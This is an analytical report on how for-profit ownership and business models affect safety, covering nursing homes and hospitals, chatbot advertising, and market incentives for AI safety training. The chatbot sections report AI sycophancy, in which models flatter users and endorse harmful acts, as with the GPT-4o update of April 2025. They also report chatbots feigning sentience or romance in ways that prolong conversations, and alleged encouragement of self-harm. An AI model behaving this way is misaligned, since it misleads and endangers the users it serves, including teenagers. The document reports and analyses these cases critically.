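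Competition helps if customers can judge quality and leave, because a contractor who cuts quality then loses income. Hart and colleagues expected this to work much better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell that a hospital has withheld care to save money. Politicians may also privatise too much if they are corrupt, because they can extract larger bribes from a buyer, or too little if they want to reward public-sector unions.

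Non-profits do not appear in this model, but its prediction about cost fits what researchers have found in care for older people. *Where's the evidence?*, a review of economic studies, found six that compared for-profit homes with other kinds, and for-profit homes had the lowest costs in all six. Low cost is good only if it comes from savings such as a lower heating bill, rather than from having fewer staff at night.

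### Average differences in care and deaths

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant differences favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 were less consistent. When the reviewers pooled the most common measures, non-profits had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, the sores that develop when staff do not move a bedridden person often enough. Non-profits also used physical restraints less and had fewer faults found by inspectors, but chance could explain both differences.

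*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* points out that there is no gold standard for measuring quality in nursing homes. Deaths are easier to count, and pressure ulcers are a fairly direct sign of neglect, but staffing is only an input to care.

The best-known figure for hospitals comes from a 2002 meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues, which *Does Ownership Matter?* summarises in an overview of systematic reviews. The meta-analysis pooled 14 American studies that adjusted for differences between patients, and found that the risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 in every 1,000 patients die at a non-profit hospital, 51 would die at a for-profit one. No patient would notice a difference this small, but it adds up to many deaths across a country. A separate study of 1.6 million patients in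 243 hospitals found that the risk of death around birth was 9.5% higher in for-profit hospitals. Payments for care were also 19% higher in for-profit hospitals, although the studies of payments varied a lot.

Newer evidence also links for-profit nursing homes to worse outcomes. A 2026 Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, found that the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit than in non-profit homes in cities and 17% higher in nearby regional areas. It found no significant difference in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. This combination is hard to interpret because for-profit homes may have been slower to send sick residents to hospital, or their residents may have been frailer in ways the records did not capture.

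### Is ownership the cause?

Nursing homes aren't randomly assigned owners, so for-profit homes may have sicker residents or be in poorer areas. Either could produce a gap in deaths even if the care were identical. Studies of dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, show how much such differences can matter. Devereaux and colleagues pooled eight dialysis studies and found 9% more deaths at for-profit centres. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* later compared hospital admissions among 400,000 American dialysis patients, adjusting for more and more differences between the patients.

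| What the comparison adjusts for | Admissions at non-profit centres, relative to for-profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% lower |
| Age, race, sex and time on dialysis | 4% lower |
| The same, plus region and how long the owner had held the centre | 2% lower |
| The same, plus care from a kidney specialist before dialysis began | No difference |

Patients at non-profit centres had apparently had better care before they arrived. The last row leaves out about 120,000 patients with no record of earlier care, which could account for part of the change. But an assessor who stopped at the second row would have blamed owners for the effects of care given before patients reached their centres. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* also found similar death rates at both kinds of centre between 1998 and 2003.

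Poor data can also make for-profit homes look safer than they are. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an older study from Illinois in which death rates were 3% lower in for-profit homes. The researchers counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital. A small study in Rhode Island found a 58% lower probability of death in for-profit homes, but it followed residents for only six months.

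Even if ownership does affect safety, the profit motive may not be the cause. American non-profits pay no tax on income, property or purchases, and *Market Care and Custody*, a 2026 policy analysis, lists this as one reason they can reinvest more in care. A company with the same tax break might narrow the gap, although its owners could also take the extra money as profit.

### What happened when private-equity firms bought nursing homes

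*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) dealt with selection more thoroughly than most studies. It covered about 12,400 American for-profit nursing homes, of which private-equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. A private-equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies largely with borrowed money and usually sells them within three to seven years. Its managers typically keep 20% of any increase in value. Every home in the study was for-profit throughout, so the results show the effect of private-equity ownership compared with other for-profit ownership, not how companies compare with charities.

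The data covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. To avoid blaming new owners for homes that were already bad, the researchers compared each home with itself before and after the sale, and with other homes in the same area and year. They found that the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the new owners also admitted healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

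To correct for this, the researchers relied on most people choosing a home close to where they live. They calculated how much nearer each patient lived to a private-equity home than to any other. Among patients who lived relatively near one, 24% went to a private-equity home, compared with 4% of the rest. The two groups were almost identical in age, sex and health, so distance worked a little like a lottery. If that 20-point difference came with a death rate 0.4 percentage points higher in the nearer group, each stay in a private-equity home would raise the chance of death by 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2 points. The full analysis, which also included the before-and-after comparison, put the increase at about 2 points. About one patient in six died during the stay or within 90 days, so this was an 11% rise. Gupta and colleagues estimated that it amounted to about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

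The homes' records suggest why deaths rose. Nursing assistants, who wash, move and feed patients, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Homes did hire more registered nurses, who handle medical care, and the relative increase in deaths was smaller among high-risk patients (8%) than among low-risk ones (14%). Interest payments more than tripled. In the best-known deal, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for $6.3 billion, about three quarters of it borrowed, and sold the buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to pay rent on them, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

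The decline in quality was concentrated in homes that relied more than average on Medicare. Government programmes, including Medicare, provide 75% of the average home's income and pay a set amount per day regardless of how good the care is. The researchers say a different payment rule might have led the same owners to behave differently.

The method assumes that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home, which nobody can prove. It also does not fully account for how private-equity firms chose which homes to buy. Some patients appear to have benefited from private-equity ownership. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio used a similar method and found little sign of worse care, though it did not look at deaths. Another found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing in homes that faced strong local competition and reduced it elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues' result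 is more persuasive because they used a large sample and studied deaths, but it does not show that the 11% applies to every for-profit owner.

### Where the gap is small or reversed

*Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit homes in Sweden. Public homes had more staff than private ones, but private homes did better on the processes of care. The public sector still owned most of the buildings, even where a private operator ran the home, which may limit how far an operator can cut costs or sell assets.

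*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* compared 10,168 homes on six measures within five price bands. For-profit homes scored lower in 23 of 30 comparisons, but the significant differences were mainly in the cheaper bands and disappeared in the most expensive one. Price and ownership together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality. This suggests that the profit motive harms quality most in homes with less money, though families who pay more may also be better at noticing poor care.

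*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 study of heart attack patients in American hospitals, found mixed results. A slightly smaller share of patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26%) than at non-profits (6.53%), but a larger share had to return within 30 days. Among those who returned, the first stay had cost about $4,300 less at for-profit hospitals. For-profit hospitals may have sent people home too early, but differences in who was admitted could also explain the pattern.

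### How far the findings apply to AI

The problem of hidden quality is the part of this evidence that applies most directly to AI. People who use a chatbot every day can judge whether it writes well, but most of them will never see how it responds to a suicidal teenager. A company's concern for its reputation is therefore likely to protect the quality of the chatbot's writing much better than the quality of its response to that teenager. Families at least have inspection ratings for nursing homes, although Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that families hardly respond to them.

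Some AI users, including children and people in a mental health crisis, are also as poorly placed to shop around as nursing home patients. The private-equity study measured harm to patients who went to a home because it was close. The nearest equivalent in AI may be people who use the assistant that came with their phone.

Cost pressure works differently in nursing homes and AI companies. Residents need staff time every day, so a home saves money on every shift it leaves short-staffed. Testing an AI model before release costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million, so a large company spends little per user and is more tempted to cut testing to save time than to save money. The costs of human review of conversations and support for users in distress do rise with the number of users, which makes them more like the cost of nursing assistants.

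The comparison between nursing homes and AI is weakest on harm to third parties. A neglectful nursing home mainly hurts its own residents, but a model that helps someone write malware hurts people who never used it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders choose non-profit status partly because customers will pay more for quality they can trust. Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so a non-profit that treats its own users well may still neglect everyone else. In Hart's model, the government cares about all of society, so it would count such harm, but only if it is the buyer.

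Developers of the most advanced models also need far more capital than a nursing home does, which is a reason against the non-profit form. Glaeser and Shleifer's point about very profitable firms is another, since the more money AI is expected to earn, the more the founders of an AI company give up by keeping it non-profit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) notes that OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit revived the question of why any operating business would choose the non-profit form.

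Nursing homes compete with others a few miles away, so a state can impose the same minimum staffing on all of them. But AI developers compete across borders, and a national rule leaves some rivals free to release models sooner.

The evidence from nursing homes and hospitals is therefore a better guide to organisations that deploy AI than to the few that develop the largest models. Hundreds of clinics and charities could use the same model for the same task, and researchers could compare how many staff each assigns to check the model's answers and how often the model harms someone. Gupta and colleagues could make this kind of comparison for nursing homes because Medicare had recorded 4.2 million stays and whether each patient died, but AI deployers keep no comparable public record.

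## Consumer chatbots: advertising, subscriptions and engagement

Chatbots have no record like Medicare's, so the evidence on whether advertising makes them less safe comes from individual companies and short experiments. Two of the best-known consumer chatbots only partly fit the usual claim, which is also the OECD's reason for asking about business models, that a service funded by advertising will maximise engagement. ChatGPT became strikingly sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of truth or their interests, almost nine months before OpenAI announced any advertising. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, was selling subscriptions at the time of the events behind the first lawsuit over a teenager's death.

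### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained what had gone wrong in more detail than companies usually give about their own mistakes.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in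 ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers.

A simplified reward with two signals shows how this could change a model. The total reward is *(1 − w)P + wU*, where *P* is an answer's score on the main signal, *U* is its score on user ratings, and *w* is the weight given to ratings. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model writes two answers. The scores are hypothetical.

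| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Praises the user's courage | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Once ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total, training favours the praise, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but it believes the update as a whole weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

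The update then passed OpenAI's pre-release checks. Results from automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

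This trial was a poor safeguard because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to what the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

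OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. This is the most useful of its promises, because it addresses the decision that failed. It is also the hardest to keep, because staff would have to let a few colleagues' misgivings hold back a version that customers apparently prefer.

### What the incentive was

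ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and carried no advertisements. OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, earned money from subscriptions and from businesses. It also had commercial reasons to please non-paying users, since some might subscribe later and a growing audience helps attract investors. But neither of OpenAI's accounts of ChatGPT's flattery mentions a revenue target or suggests that anyone chose flattery to make money. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence that the product was good.

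That mistake does not depend on a particular revenue source. A well-meaning charity could also make it by training a chatbot on its clients' thumbs-up ratings. The question is then whether users reward flattery, and how strongly.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts described in another set of statements. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so sycophancy predated the April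 2025 update, and undoing that update would not have eliminated it.

The team then tested the effects on people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The final version of the research, which Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, added a third experiment with 801 people.

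| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

These results support the idea that an operator can gain from a product that gives worse advice. But in the live chat, the researchers made the comparison harsh by instructing the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People unsurprisingly liked this less, and a gap of only 13% suggests that many of them would tolerate criticism. The participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody tracked whether they came back.

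*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave 500 participants a fairer choice. They had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they apparently knew they were choosing comfort over help. Still, more than two in five participants chose one of the other two chatbots, and a company could serve them well with a more candid product.

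Neither experiment covers the months over which a habit forms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses real conversations, including some from people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also went with longer conversations. The analysis allowed for how far into the conversation each message came, but it could not show that romance kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. In either case, if an operator rewards long conversations, training would favour such messages.

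### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans on January 16 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and began showing advertisements in the United States on February 9. They appear on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US, but not on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or the plans for businesses and schools. Under the launch terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could turn advertisements off if they accepted fewer free messages each day.

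OpenAI's own rules require it to label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but cannot see anyone's conversations. But OpenAI itself uses the current conversation and, depending on the settings, past chats to choose which advertisement to show. At launch, it did not show advertisements to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It also made a promise about engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

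ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 advertisements were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30. The rate may fall again in January. Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue, which the company has projected at about $35 billion for 2026.

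The test began with logged-in adults, but by May advertisers in the US could also reach people who had not logged in, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported. OpenAI has less information for estimating the ages of these users. In October, it announced image advertisements that would first appear while ChatGPT was generating a picture. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes placement checks meant to keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. None of these changes breaks the rule on separate answers, but they show how much the rules allow advertising to expand.

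### What an extra message is worth

Whether advertising gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations depends partly on how much it costs to answer a message. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*, advertisers initially paid $60 per thousand times an ad appeared, or 6 cents each time. Suppose that answering a message costs 1 cent, and that a change to the model leads someone to send 100 more messages a month. These figures and those below are hypothetical, except for the 6 cents.

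| User | Extra income | Extra cost | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no advertising | None | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Free, an advertisement with one message in ten | $0.60 | $1.00 | −$0.40 |
| Free, an advertisement with one message in four | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Pays $20 a month and no likelier to renew | None | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Pays $20 a month and 6 percentage points likelier to renew | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.20 |

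Advertising ties a chatbot company's income to use more directly than subscriptions do, but a company that shows few advertisements can still lose money on a heavy user. A subscription service can profit from heavy use if the habit leads the user to renew. Under both models, the incentive to encourage use grows as computing gets cheaper.

The way advertisers pay has also changed. By August, most ChatGPT campaigns were either billed per click or designed to produce a particular outcome, such as a purchase. Under these terms, a short conversation about mattresses might earn OpenAI a lot, while a long one about loneliness earns little or nothing, especially if OpenAI manages to keep advertisements out of it. The more immediate incentive may therefore be to steer people towards things they can buy. Emotional conversations could still bring in revenue indirectly if they lead people to turn to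 ChatGPT first for everything else.

OpenAI says it resists both temptations. Outsiders could test part of this by repeatedly asking free and Plus accounts the same shopping questions and counting how often each recommends a brand that advertises. Both accounts would have to use the same model, since a difference between models could look like bias. The promise about time spent is harder to verify. In 2025, OpenAI included usage patterns in the trials that helped it decide whether to release an update. Using such data to choose between versions can shape a product even if nobody uses it as a training target. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish the measures.

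### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot would carry no advertisements or paid product placements. The company gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, where advertising would give a chatbot's developer a reason to look for a sale as well as to address stress, habits and surroundings. It argued that even advertisements clearly separated from answers would encourage a company to maximise the time users spend with its chatbot, although the best answer may be a short one that ends the conversation.

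Anthropic's strongest argument is that advertising tends to become part of revenue targets and product plans over time, and companies then relax the limits they began with. The extension of ChatGPT's advertisements to logged-out users is a mild example. Anthropic acknowledged that opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably decide differently.

The pledge was also good marketing. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial attacking advertising in chatbots, which PPC Land covered in *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Having made the pledge publicly, Anthropic would find a reversal embarrassing, but it left room for one by promising to explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the policy.

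Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it benefits when customers enjoy Claude enough to renew. This gives it an incentive besides helping users, even without advertising, contrary to what the company suggested. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including one of Anthropic's, and found sycophancy to be widespread across the group. The pledge is still useful because it rules out the hidden sale in the sleep example, but it doesn't address training on approval.

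### A model of quality, advertising and price

A company that sells several plans also has to decide how good to make each one. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that chooses the quality, advertising and price of every plan at once. Better answers cost more to produce but make advertising more valuable, because a more capable model is better at identifying what the user wants to buy. Advertising also reduces the quality the user gets.

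In the model, this loss can happen in two ways. A sponsor's payment may affect how the chatbot selects, ranks or describes products, so the user gets worse advice. Even if answers stay independent, users may trust them less or withhold details that the chatbot needs. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising label, because they saw the AI as less neutral. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

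In the model, each customer places a value *θ*, between 0 and 1, on a unit of useful quality. The company knows how these values are spread across customers but not any one person's value. If it improves a cheap plan, some customers on expensive plans will switch down unless it cuts their prices too. The company's gain from serving a customer is therefore *θ* minus an allowance for those lost payments. If values are spread evenly, this comes to *θ − (1 − θ)*, or *2θ − 1*, which is negative for anyone whose *θ* is below one half. A company that relied on subscriptions alone would offer these people nothing useful, even though they would value the service. Advertising revenue can make it worth serving some of them.

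Advertising can also leave people on other plans worse off. In the model, a partly ad-supported plan between the free and ad-free ones is worse than it would have been without advertising, which lets the company charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it. Suppose the ad-free plan is worth $50 a month to a heavy user, while the middle plan is worth $30 and costs $15. The middle plan would leave this user $15 better off, so the ad-free plan has to do the same, and the company can charge at most $35 for it. If advertising reduces the middle plan's value to this user to $24 and its price falls to $12, it would leave them only $12 better off, and the company can charge $38 for the same ad-free plan.

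ChatGPT's plans roughly follow this structure, with Go in the middle. If the model applies, advertising benefits some free users, while Go users and people who pay to avoid ads are worse off than under subscriptions alone. But the model assumes a monopoly. A Plus subscriber who dislikes a price rise can switch to Claude or Gemini, which should limit how much OpenAI can gain from a weak middle plan. The result describes an incentive, and it is impossible to tell from OpenAI's prices alone whether the company acted on it.

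Ji and colleagues also found that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off than either no limit or a ban. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful while leaving some advertising to pay for them. "Quality" in this model means how capable and useful the service is, so the result does not show how much advertising is safe for a child or a person in crisis. A narrower rule may suit these users better. Senator Edward Markey has introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would ban advertising to minors in chatbots.

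### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI depends more heavily on engagement than ChatGPT does, because conversation is the whole product. Its users talk to historical figures, cartoon villains and invented companions. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) reports that one character, Guy Best Friend, has had 95 million interactions, and cites an August 2025 estimate of 20 to 28 million monthly users, about 53% of them under 25. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73% had used an AI companion, and the most common reason they gave was entertainment.

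Character.AI introduced a subscription at $9.99 a month in 2023 and later added advertising. It also relied on investors, and in August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders. A large and devoted audience helped the company attract subscribers, advertisers and investment. A conversation with a companion chatbot has no natural end, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT a tax question is finished once they have the answer.

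In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and keep him attached, and that the characters had held sexual conversations with him. She also alleged that he had used his snack money to pay for the subscription. Two Texas families sued that December, alleging that characters had exposed one child to sexual content and encouraged another to harm himself.

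Character.AI denied responsibility and argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product's design had caused the harm.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What it announced |
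|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's suit | Pop-ups with a crisis line and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | The Texas families' suit | A separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
| September and October 2025 | More suits, and a federal inquiry into companion chatbots | An end to open-ended chat for users under 18, from November 25, 2025 |

In its inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, how they make money from engagement. The dates don't prove that legal pressure caused each change, since work on a new feature can start months before a company announces it. But the final step, unlike the pop-ups, was costly to Character.AI because it took the core product away from a group of keen users. The company had not taken that step while its only reason to do so was ethical.

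Kommers and Holtzman expect other companies to follow Character.AI into entertainment, because selling tools for work may not repay the huge sums invested in AI. They argue this choice will shape the technology more than any other consideration. That may be too strong, given how much large developers earn from businesses. But if they are even partly right, more companies will have products for which a longer conversation counts as success.

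### The state suits against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces similar claims. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. Their central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm as well.

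OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. The allegations remain unproven. They concern OpenAI's public statements as well as ChatGPT's behavior, so the states may not need to show that a particular revenue source led to a particular death. A company that advertised its product as safe could be liable whether its revenue came from advertisers or subscribers.

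Lawsuits like these could change the calculations in the table of extra messages. Keeping a distressed teenager talking for another hour might earn a company a few cents or help secure a renewal, but the company would have less reason to do it if it expected to pay damages for any harm that followed. Large developers can afford substantial damages, but it is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a particular harm, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and some of them would have come to harm without it.

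### Free access and the freedom to leave

The main defence of advertising is that it funds access for people who cannot or will not pay. OpenAI makes this argument in nearly all of its announcements, and it has some merit. A free user with a medical question or a homework problem may gain far more from a good model than they lose by seeing a labelled advertisement for hot sauce. Ji and colleagues' model supports the argument for the people at the bottom, but gives no reason to think that everyone benefits. Anthropic widens access in other ways, including a free version of Claude, discounts for non-profits and training for teachers. It has to fund these from the same money as everything else it does, whereas advertising revenue grows with the number of free users.

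One argument for subscriptions is that paying customers leave a product that harms them, so a company that depends on them has to treat them well. This argument holds for faults that customers notice. For example, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was so flattering that users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Subscribers can also judge a service over a longer period than someone rating a single response, because they decide every month whether it is still worth the money.

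It works much less well for flattery that people enjoy. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the sycophantic model as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. People who mistake agreement for honest advice have no reason to cancel. The person harmed may also be someone other than the subscriber, such as a partner who never gets an apology. In Garcia's account, her son kept paying for the service.

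Subscribers can become strongly attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

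## Selling models to businesses: when competition pays for safety

Businesses that buy AI have less use for flattery than subscribers who mistake agreement for honest advice. If a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund policy, the agency has to deal with the angry customer and may end up in court. It therefore has good reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, which gives developers a reason to build one. This is the strongest argument that the profit motive can make AI safer. The opposing argument is that developers may cut testing short because a rival is about to release a better model. Researchers have formalized both arguments, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about who is competing and who is harmed.

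### Why a travel agency would pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The AI lowers each firm's costs but occasionally gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firm then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer pays nothing directly, because it does not control how firms adapt and use its model.

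The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add to its own version, and finally the firms compete for customers. If a firm adds *k* training examples and the developer supplies *n*, the firm benefits from *K = k + n^ρ* examples. The parameter *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples transfer to the firm's task. A model with no extra safety training has *n* = 1.

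Serving one unit of demand costs the firm *a + b/K^β*, so more safety data reduces the cost of accidents, but by less and less. One more example costs *λ* and adds *βbA/K^(1+β)* to profit. The firm keeps adding examples until the two are equal, which happens when *K* reaches

*k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))*

The firm supplies whatever the developer has not, so *k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)*. The symbols in the formula are:

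- *b*, the accident cost per unit sold when the model has had no extra safety training
- *β*, how quickly accidents become rarer as safety data grow
- *λ*, the cost of one training example
- *A*, how much profit a firm loses for each unit by which its costs rise

The last of these depends on the market: *A = 2[2 + γ(m − 2)]Mq / {(2 − γ)[2 + γ(m − 1)]}*, where *m* is the number of firms, *M* is the size of the market, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the firms' products are. Each firm sells *q = (1 − a − w)/[2 + γ(m − 1)]* per consumer, where *a* is its unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *w* is the developer's computing cost per unit, and 1 is the most anyone would pay.

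Competition affects safety through *A*. A firm with a safer model has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so a cartel that set safety spending for every firm would choose less than competing firms do. The figures below use Tsoy's formulas for a hypothetical market in which *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.5 and *bM(1 − a − w)/λ* is one million.

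| Competing firms | Safety examples per firm in the market | Best for industry profit | Best for profits and consumers | Best if users also suffer unpaid harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 653 | 566 | 748 | 980 |
| 5 | 540 | 354 | 559 | 750 |
| 10 | 435 | 218 | 421 | 576 |

Competing firms train their models more than a cartel would in every row, which is Tsoy's main result in favour of competition. But each new competitor reduces the others' sales, so they have less profit to protect by preventing accidents. Going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's safety data by a third, so a more crowded market is not safer.

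Whether the market spends enough depends on whose losses are counted. For firms and consumers together, markets with two or five firms spend too little, and markets with ten spend slightly too much. That measure leaves out harm to users that the firms do not pay for, which Tsoy adds in an extension. The last column shows the case where this harm is as large as the firms' own accident costs and training can reduce all of it. The market then spends too little in every row. If training cannot prevent much of the harm, the market can instead spend too much, because a cheaper and safer service attracts more use and so causes more accidents in total.

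### What the developer earns from safety

In the basic model, the developer never pays for an accident, but firms will pay a higher fee for a safer product. The developer negotiates a share of each firm's gain, and the stronger its bargaining power, the larger that share. Suppose better training would save each of 20 firms $1 million a year and the developer could capture 40% of this in fees. The developer would earn $8 million, so it would turn down the training if it cost $12 million, even though the firms would save $20 million in total. The firms would gain by contributing the other $4 million, but each negotiates its fee separately.

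Developers often charge businesses by the token, a short chunk of text. This raises a business's costs with every sale it makes, which discourages use. In the model, a fixed subscription earns the developer more and leads it to invest more in safety.

If the developer underspends on training, safety becomes more expensive but doesn't fall, as long as each firm makes up the difference by training its own model to *k_m*. This is less reassuring in practice, because a large bank can retrain a language model on its own data but a travel agency with six employees probably can't.

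### Audits, fines and subsidies

In this market, a minimum safety standard for firms' finished models has no effect unless it is above *k_m*. If an audit forces the developer to add training, the firms add less, and the total stays the same until the developer's training alone exceeds *k_m*. The audit can still save money, because the developer does work once that every firm would otherwise repeat.

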